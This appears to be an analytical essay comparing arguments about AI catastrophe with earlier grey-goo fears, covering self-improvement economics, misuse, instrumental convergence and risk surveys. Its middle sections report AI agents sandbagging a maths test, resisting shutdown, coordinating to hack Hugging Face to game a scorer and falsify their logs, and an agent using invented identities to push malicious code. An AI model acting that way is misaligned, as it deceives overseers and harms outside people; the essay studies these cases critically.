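AI systems now help to write the software that trains their successors, so the feedback that Good imagined has begun in a weak form. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude models write 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released a preview of its coding agent. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, feedback does not imply runaway growth. Almost any technology helps with its own improvement to some extent, and whether growth runs away depends on how much it helps.

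Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate this. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if companies hired no more researchers and bought no more computers. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

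Each quantity is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if it is below 1, progress would gradually slow unless people kept adding researchers and computers.

Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the return to research, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured on a scale derived from Epoch AI's index. For acceleration to sustain itself, an extra point on the index would then have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). From engineers' reports about their own work, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product of the three quantities is then about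 0.6, below the 1 needed, although they think it has been rising.

This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, ranging from 2.5 times a year for the largest models to ten times a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the lower figure raises the threshold to about 18%, and the higher one reduces it to about 7%, which today's 9% would already exceed. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the true threshold is higher because each unit of effort is achieving less.

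The figure of 9% also rests on weak data. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic has reported a roughly fourfold gain. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these numbers measures discoveries, and a programmer can write a lot of code without learning anything new about how to train a model.

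Results were less impressive in a more direct test, reported by The Decoder, in which METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already optimised the training heavily, needing about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain and spending most of that time on ideas that failed. The AI models could use up to $10,000 of computing but made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and lists several prominent researchers who think AI is so far picking only the low-hanging fruit. Thorstad's point about ideas would predict this, though more capable AI could find harder improvements.

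Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose AI is improving one part of the training software that already runs at half its maximum speed. AI can at most double that part's speed, and then the acceleration stops. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at work whose results a computer can't check.

Two members of the team nevertheless wrote in a METR note that the evidence for such bottlenecks was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is consistent with the later finding that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had nearly doubled in pace. That finding does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because some of it could have come from Anthropic spending more.

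Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has demonstrated runaway self-improvement. But his claim that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" is too confident for the weaker forms of the idea. Researchers can at least measure the feedback now and watch whether it strengthens.

### What remains without runaway self-improvement

Misuse requires only that some AI system can give an attacker expert help, whether or not the system gained that ability by improving itself. Concentration of power and people's gradual loss of influence could also happen without self-improvement, since people could hand over power to systems that improve by a few per cent a year. Slower progress would give the public more time to object, which should make these outcomes somewhat less likely, but still possible.

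Misaligned agents are a harder case. Thorstad says several writers have tried to argue that they pose a risk without relying on the singularity hypothesis. Joe Carlsmith, for example, relies on more ordinary abilities such as hacking, earning money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad thinks this is an improvement but sees three new difficulties. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to react. If it is less powerful, someone must show how it could destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. And if it is far off, research on today's systems may be irrelevant.

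The worry about distance has weakened since 2024. AI can improve quickly without improving itself, because companies can spend revenue and investors' money on more computers, and present systems are advancing fast enough for safety research on them to remain useful for a while. Whether AI could become powerful enough to defeat armies and governments is still an open question. A system that can work on a computer for a month without help is very useful, but it is far from that powerful.

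| Route | Without runaway self-improvement | What a critic would have to show instead |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Survives | Defences will keep up with attackers |
| Misaligned agents | Survives in a weaker form | AI will not be able to overpower people, or will not try |
| Concentration of power | Survives, probably more slowly | Other people can still check whoever controls the AI |
| Gradual loss of influence | Survives, probably more slowly | People can take back decisions they have delegated |

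Nielsen defends the other routes, but he also thinks that the debate has given too much attention to AI systems escaping control, and that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever used it. In his example, an AI system obeys a member of a doomsday cult who asks it to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines.

Some people do want to cause mass death. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and it made sarin, a nerve gas. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders intended, and Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence that most such groups have lacked. Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests,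 but Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining a freely available model for a few hundred dollars made it much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

This argument does not need self-improvement, because Nielsen assumes that superintelligence has arrived and says it doesn't matter how. That is a large assumption, and a critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible will reject it. The argument also depends on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nielsen frames as the question of whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen suggests as candidates an engineered virus, home-made nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Refuting one candidate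 would leave the others, so the argument is less exposed to a single objection than grey goo was. It would still fail if defences against all of them proved good enough.

Nielsen accepts that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and that superintelligent systems would help with defence too. He doubts that institutions can adapt quickly enough, but he has no model of how attack and defence would develop. He compares the present debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they relied on different simple models. The comparison is fair, and by making it he concedes that the argument about AI is still at an early stage.

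Nielsen thinks research on keeping AI under control may increase the danger overall, because it also makes AI easier to sell. This doesn't follow as easily as his other conclusions. A commenter on the essay replied that developers could align an AI system with the principle of not creating technologies that human institutions can't handle. That would help only if nearly every powerful system followed the principle, and Nielsen argues that people can easily remove safeguards.

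### When the AI scenario contains nanotechnology

Some accounts of an AI takeover include molecular manufacturing as a step, so any objection to assemblers also applies to those accounts. In the best-known one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a hostile AI that builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and common elements in the air. They spread around the world on the jet stream, enter people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a prediction of the method it would choose.

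In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) compared the scenario with real research. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but the Nanofactory Collaboration had studied how to build with diamond. Its calculations showed that two of its proposed tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tip touching the surface of another tool would tear off hydrogen atoms and become useless. In one set of simulations, the better of two designs failed to leave its carbon on the surface four times out of five. Moriarty told titotal that his group had given up on diamond after ten months, obtaining only a few blurred images of the surface, and had moved to silicon.

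In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the existing rate of research. The recent experiments on silicon by Cowie and colleagues suggest that depositing carbon is less of an obstacle than it seemed then. But they made no progress on the other things Yudkowsky's machines would need, including a way to gather raw materials, a source of power and a way to move.

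Kokotajlo replied that titotal had answered the wrong question. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, not how long human scientists would take. He thought it about 80% likely that a self-copying diamondoid factory was possible in principle. He guessed there was a 50% chance of seeing some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would use diamondoid.

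For diamondoid, titotal put the chance that such a factory was possible at 10% or less, because "we only need one step to be unworkable" for the whole process to fail. But titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was possible if any material was allowed. The two therefore agree more than they first appear to, and much of their disagreement is about speed. An AI system can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. A superintelligence might waste fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many it would need.

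Without nanotechnology, the misaligned system loses a way to kill everyone suddenly while depending on nobody. It would have to use an engineered disease, hacked weapons or human helpers, or wait until people had put it in charge of robots and infrastructure. The commenter on Nielsen's essay describes this last possibility, in which AI systems spread through the economy in fairly ordinary robots and then together deprive people of what they need to live. These methods are slower or easier to notice, and the system would also need power stations and chip factories to keep working without the people who ran them. A sudden takeover is therefore less likely, but a slower one remains possible, and the other three routes are unaffected.

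Anyone whose confidence in the case for AI risk came partly from the nanotechnology example should still lower it. Yudkowsky presumably chose the example because he found it convincing, and if the most convincing example has serious problems, the alternatives may also be harder than they look. The precedent argument applies too, because the scenario relies on the same unbuilt technology and on one of the same forecasters: in 1999, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

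## What changes when the danger is an agent with goals and not a machine that copies itself?

Grey goo would have been dangerous because it multiplied. A replicator would not have needed to understand anything or respond to people trying to stop it, as long as it made copies faster than they could destroy them. A misaligned AI agent would be dangerous because it would keep working towards some outcome and change its methods when people got in the way, so people would have to stop it in a different way.

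### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the calculation Drexler used to introduce the idea in 1986. He estimated that a replicator, including its arms, computer and instructions on tape, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

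If only the first machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies also build, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds:

36,000 seconds ÷ 1,000 seconds = 36 doublings

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

If the atoms are mostly carbon, 69 billion of these machines weigh little more than a milligram. About eight hours later the population weighs a ton, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day". It grows about a thousandfold every ten doublings, which take a little under three hours. Someone who noticed the machines late would therefore have very little time to act.

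Drexler's replicator was floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, with a supply of energy. Outdoors it would have to find both.

### What would slow grey goo down

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) made what he called a first attempt to calculate the limits on "ecophagy", his word for the eating of the biosphere. He wrote the paper shortly after Joy's essay appeared, while working for a nanotechnology company.

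He assumed a smaller and faster machine than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. Without other limits, one such machine could turn all the carbon in living things into replicators in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He then looked for such limits.

Energy was one. Ordinary rock contains far too little to run such machines, and sunlight supplies at most about 10 million joules per square metre in an eight-hour day. The living matter on a square metre of land contains about ten times as much, so replicators would consume plants and animals for fuel as well as for carbon. Three other limits affect the speed:

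| Limit | Freitas's figure | What would weaken the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading on the wind | About 30 days from a single release | A million evenly spaced releases, which cut the time to 40 minutes |
| Scarce elements | Up to 41 times slower while machines collect sulphur | A design that uses less sulphur |
| Waste heat | About 20 months if warming is to stay near 4°C | Much more efficient machines, for which no design exists |

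Waste heat is the most important of these. Forming chemical bonds releases heat, which Freitas put at about 100 million joules for each kilogram of replicators. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space, so there is a minimum time for any given temperature:

minimum time = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at that temperature − heat it receives from the sun)

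Earth's living matter has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and converting it at 100 million joules per kilogram would release 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth about 4°C warmer would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives. Radiating away the released energy at that rate would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more. Even if the surface reached the boiling point of water, the final round of copying would take about 12 days.

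Freitas seems optimistic in concluding that watchful governments could detect every version of grey goo early enough to respond. In one of his own examples, airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide could darken the whole sky in two days, with about three and a half hours between blocking 1% of the sunlight and blocking all of it. He hoped better dust monitors would detect them sooner. His heat limit also depends on the efficiency of machines that nobody has built. Drexler had suggested that a thousandth of the energy might be enough, in which case the final round of copying could take less than 20 minutes without boiling anything.

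The study shows that 36 doublings in a bottle are a poor guide to what would happen outdoors, but it doesn't show that grey goo would be harmless. When Freitas and Merkle wrote together four years later, they still thought that effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

Freitas also thought such a machine was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because it would have to digest many kinds of living matter, find every element it needed and survive outdoors. He made one exception, for experiments intended to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve.

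### Factories that need no replicators

Chris Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" argues that a molecular factory needs none of the things a runaway replicator would need. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press account of the paper, lists them: a complete set of instructions for copying itself, equipment for turning living matter into parts, a way to move around, and no built-in limit. The factory would consist of simple robot arms fixed in place, like an assembly line, and would run on purified raw materials. An arm removed from it would be inert, and the whole factory would be about as mobile as a desktop printer.

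Such a factory could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially without any machine that could operate on its own in the natural environment. Phoenix and Drexler said that the earlier machines engineers would need along the way would also be tools that could not operate by themselves. Building grey goo would therefore take deliberate and difficult effort.

If they were right, engineers could remove the most frightening property of molecular manufacturing without losing the benefits. Freitas recommended an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, and manufacturers would have lost little by complying.

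Doing the same with goal-directed agents is much harder. Customers pay for an AI agent because it can work towards an outcome without detailed instructions and find another way when the first one fails. Developers can limit what an agent can access or how long it works, but persistence is a large part of what they are selling.

### Why many goals favour the same steps

People who worry about misaligned agents argue that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Their concern therefore doesn't depend on an agent hating anyone or wanting to survive for its own sake.

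Suppose an agent's work can end in ten ways. Nine are possible only if the agent keeps running, and the tenth is that someone switches it off immediately. If the agent's goal is random, so that each ending is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, the agent does best by staying on in 90% of cases. Money, computing power and access to other systems are likewise useful because they make more endings possible.

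The argument depends on the assumption about random goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the general version as a claim about an average over all theoretically possible goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they can try to train an agent that prefers to finish a job and stop, or to stop whenever someone asks. Gaining resources also takes time and may attract attention, so it would be wasted effort for an agent with ten minutes of work to do. The argument is strongest for agents with ambitious, open-ended goals and enough foresight to plan for them.

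### How training can produce goals that nobody chose

Engineers would have to design a replicator to consume living matter, but nobody writes a modern AI system's goals line by line. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so the developer's intention affects the result only through that reward.

Training can go wrong even when the reward seems reasonable. If a program is trained to collect a coin in a computer game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, the program may learn to run to the right instead. Nobody can tell the difference during training, because both behaviours earn full reward. If someone moves the coin, the program may run straight past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

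Summerfield and colleagues are sceptical about much of the evidence for misaligned agents, but they accept that there are good theoretical reasons for concern and give two more. First, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many accounts of people deceiving others and seizing power. Second, agents set intermediate goals that nobody gave them, as when an agent writing a program decides to download software it needs.

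An unintended goal could therefore appear by accident, while grey goo, on Freitas's account, almost certainly could not. His exception for evolved artificial life supports the comparison, because evolution also selects for results and leaves the mechanism to chance. But an unintended goal is much easier to produce than a dangerous one, and a program that runs past a coin is harmless.

### Fixed behaviour and changing behaviour

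Defenders against a replicator with fixed behaviour would need only one method of destroying it, because that method would work on every copy. They would still have to apply it fast enough and in enough places. Freitas thought they would have other advantages too, because they could prepare in advance and because disabling a complicated machine takes less energy than building one.

A countermeasure against an agent can change the behaviour it is meant to stop. If the agent meets an obstacle, it may look for another route, ask somebody for help or try to hide what it is doing. An agent that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so a good result is weaker evidence of what it will do later. Defenders may have to anticipate responses they have not yet seen.

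However, because an agent can respond, people can instruct it, correct it, or train it to value something else, which they could not do with a replicator. The agent may also notice by itself that an action is wrong. Researchers can find out whether real agents behave as the pessimistic accounts predict by running experiments and investigating incidents.

### An experiment with mathematics questions

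Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a language model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research. They then gave it a mathematics test, both with and without a warning that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. The model did worse with the warning, and the reasoning it wrote before answering included a statement that it needed to underperform.

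The comparison between the two conditions shows that the added information, not the difficulty of the questions, caused the drop. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason to cheat. The result is evidence that a model can deliberately hide an ability when its instructions make that useful, but it gives little evidence about whether a model would do so otherwise.

In another experiment, models were working through a series of mathematics problems when they received an instruction to shut down. Some of them prevented the shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. This could be the self-preservation that instrumental convergence predicts, or the models may have kept trying to finish because training had rewarded them for finishing sets of problems.

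### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported on the attack the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other.

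OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw and was told it would fail if it used any other method. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but many of those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, found traces of one another, and set up a shared message board.

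About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues call highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI has released. Most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining ones the next day.

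Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to find out how the automatic scoring program worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less, because the agents had already found a way to produce them. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached each answer, and they put a great deal of work into defeating that check. This is good evidence that their behaviour depended on what they expected to lead to a passing score. A machine with fixed behaviour would not have changed course because of a false belief about the scoring.

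The agents gained access to other computers and accounts because it was useful for their task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they showed little sign of trying to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. A few that lost access near the end waited or told the rest. The prediction about resources therefore fit their behavior better than the prediction about survival, at least in agents whose reward depended on a test score.

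Their reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They took part because they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some situations, which may partly explain this. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also mentions an agent that called another agent's activity malicious and decided not to get involved.

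At least 20% of the agents in the records expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain falsified entries, all of them small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to mislead the scoring program, not people. Their motive is somewhat reassuring, but a falsified record would mislead a human reader just as well.

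These findings have several weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say the report mentions any omission that is important to their conclusions. They could not run their own tests on the main model involved. They also had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

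In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair as a description of what agents can do together. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### The UK institute's 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters to find out the most the models could do.

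In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to real public software. It researched the software's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

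An agent can change its behaviour in response to resistance, as this one did when it wrote to the maintainer under another name. A replicator that met resistance would not have done this.

According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden it to contact outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that its targets were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

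Most of the actions in the table came from one sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The table therefore does not measure how often each model misbehaves. The evaluation does show that agents can misbehave in this way without anyone asking them to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presented the incident as a sign of a growing problem of control, but a single evaluation cannot show whether the problem is growing.

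In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the kind of unsanctioned action that AISI reported "genie behavior". The comparison is with a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted. Neither the comparison nor AISI's explanation requires malice from the agent.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Some researchers think the evidence doesn't justify describing AI systems in terms of goals and scheming. Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at AISI, argued this a year before the incidents. They compare research on whether AI systems scheme (secretly and strategically pursue misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

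Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which her trainers took as an expression she had composed herself. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee named Nim, recorded every interaction and analysed them statistically. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange, with no grammar. Perhaps he had learned only that he would get food if he kept signing.

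Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. Researchers have an incentive to find something dramatic, rely on striking anecdotes, and often lack proper comparison conditions or a clear account of what would count against their claim. In one well-known experiment, researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reported that it sometimes took unethical actions to do so, but it may simply have been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

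The 2026 incidents weaken some of this criticism. Nobody had told the agents to succeed at all costs in either case, and the instructions in OpenAI's test explicitly ruled out other methods. We can also establish that an agent created false identities or broke into a company's computers without the kind of interpretation that Nim's gestures required. And it is hard to explain hundreds of agents dividing up work for several days as random behavior like Nim's signing.

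Other parts of the criticism still apply. Both incidents were accidents, so nobody had designed a comparison condition in advance. The explanations of motive also rely partly on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced them. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers slipped hints about the right answer into multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases.

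### Is a goal a cause or a description?

A deeper objection is that the word "goal" may describe a pattern in an agent's behaviour rather than its cause. People say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, which predicts what it will do, but nothing inside it resembles a desire. Likewise, an AI agent that attacks a company "in order to" pass a test may be reproducing, step by step, the kind of thing hackers do in its training data.

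The distinction often makes no difference to someone defending a computer network. If an agent keeps finding new routes to the same result, the defender should expect another attempt, whatever is going on inside the agent. The comparison between grey goo and agents depends on this kind of persistence, and the incidents are evidence of it.

The distinction matters much more for predicting behaviour in new situations. If the agents have a stable goal, such as getting a high score, they may cheat wherever there is a score to raise. If they have learned a pattern that appears mainly in very difficult hacking problems, the cheating might never spread to other work. Neither would be close to an agent that tries to take control of a country. Researchers could learn more by varying one factor at a time, such as whether the task is possible, whether cheating helps, or whether the agent believes the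 targets are real, and recording whether the behaviour still tends towards the same result. AISI's observation that some agents misbehaved even when they could have succeeded honestly is a start, but it came from a mistake in the instructions, not a planned comparison.

### Where the contrast breaks down

The contrast applies to only one of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. When people misuse AI or use it to concentrate power, they supply the goals, and the system doesn't need any of its own.

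Software can also copy itself, so the line between agents and replicators is less clear. Evaluators already test whether AI models have the skills this takes, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy on another machine. An agent that copied itself would combine both dangers, because it could adapt as well as multiply. It would face limits much like those Freitas calculated. A large model needs specialised chips, which are far scarcer than sulphur. The chips also use electricity and give off heat, which whoever pays for the power may notice. The agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't need to copy themselves, because OpenAI had started them all.

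The contrast also fails if grey goo would itself need AI, as one contributor to an online forum argued. To consume the biosphere, replicators would have to find materials, process them, build parts and decide where to go next, while people with technology of their own tried to destroy them. The contributor thought that only intelligent machines could do all this, which would make grey goo a problem of misaligned AI.

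Other people on the forum objected that diseases do enormous harm without any intelligence. A replicator that needed only carbon dioxide and water would find both almost everywhere. A malicious designer could work out simple rules for hiding and spreading in advance, as the author of a computer virus does, and build them into the machines. These are good objections to the claim that every replicator must be intelligent. They also support Phoenix and Drexler, since in the most dangerous version a person plans the attack and builds the machines for it.

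## Who raises the alarm about each technology, and what do they stand to gain?

Drexler both promoted the assembler and warned about it, but few scientists working at the nanometre scale shared his fear of runaway replicators. By contrast, many people who build or study AI say it could lead to human extinction. This difference weakens the precedent argument if their concern reflects what they know about AI, but matters much less if they use warnings to sell the product.

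### The scientists who did not fear nanobots

Chemists who dismissed assemblers stood to gain from it. Smalley had asked Congress to fund nanotechnology before he accused Drexler, in 2003, of scaring children with a monster that could never exist. The National Nanotechnology Initiative funded almost none of Drexler's programme, and its leaders would have found their budget harder to defend if politicians had associated nanotechnology with the end of the world.

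But scientists did admit to other dangers. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared a postal survey of 363 American nanotechnology researchers with a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults. The researchers came from a group of about 1,000 whose papers on the subject other scientists had cited at least five times. Both surveys asked about seven possible drawbacks in identical words.

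The public worried more than the scientists about loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots. The scientists worried more about pollution and health. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech’s health, environment impacts worry scientists*, more than 30% of scientists were concerned about health, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% were concerned about pollution, compared with 15%. Self-replicating robots were the least common concern in both groups. NNI's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) reports that about one in twenty researchers and one in ten members of the public considered "nanobots" a risk.

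In earlier controversies over nuclear energy and genetically modified food, scientists had usually seen less danger than the public. The nanotechnology researchers, however, were more worried than the public about two risks that could have brought regulation to their own laboratories, so their lack of concern about robots is hard to explain as a simple defence of their field. But most of them did not work on assemblers, and having written a much-cited paper on nanoparticles did not make them experts on the subject.

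### What AI researchers say

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest survey. Grace's team collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

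The survey asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause either human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The researchers were divided on the pace of development. When asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A larger share, 72%, favoured more safety research.

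Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Some of those researchers have stated their views publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

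Other experts reject these warnings. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026) names among them Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. But it also quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9%. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found no agreement among 25 leading researchers from companies and universities on whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

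### Who answers, and what the survey asks

Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, so worried researchers may be over-represented. Even if everyone who did not reply would have given a chance below 10%, the roughly 760 researchers who gave 10% or more (51% of the 1,489 who answered the question) would still equal about 4% of the addresses contacted. In Scheufele's survey, one researcher in twenty is about 18 people, and they only had to call the robots a risk.

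The bias is probably smaller than that. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply, but those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of risk than average, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result.

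Grace's best evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median is that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. But that agreement also means the answer probably does not depend much on expertise.

Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

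Wording matters as well. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that they are not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems to point the other way. It asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The surveys differ less than their conclusions suggest, because they asked about different things:

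| Survey | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Chance of extinction or a similar permanent loss of power | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Concern about powerful AI with the wrong goals, over 30 years | 46% called for substantial or extreme concern |
| University College London | Main concern, in the respondent's own words | 3% named existential risk |
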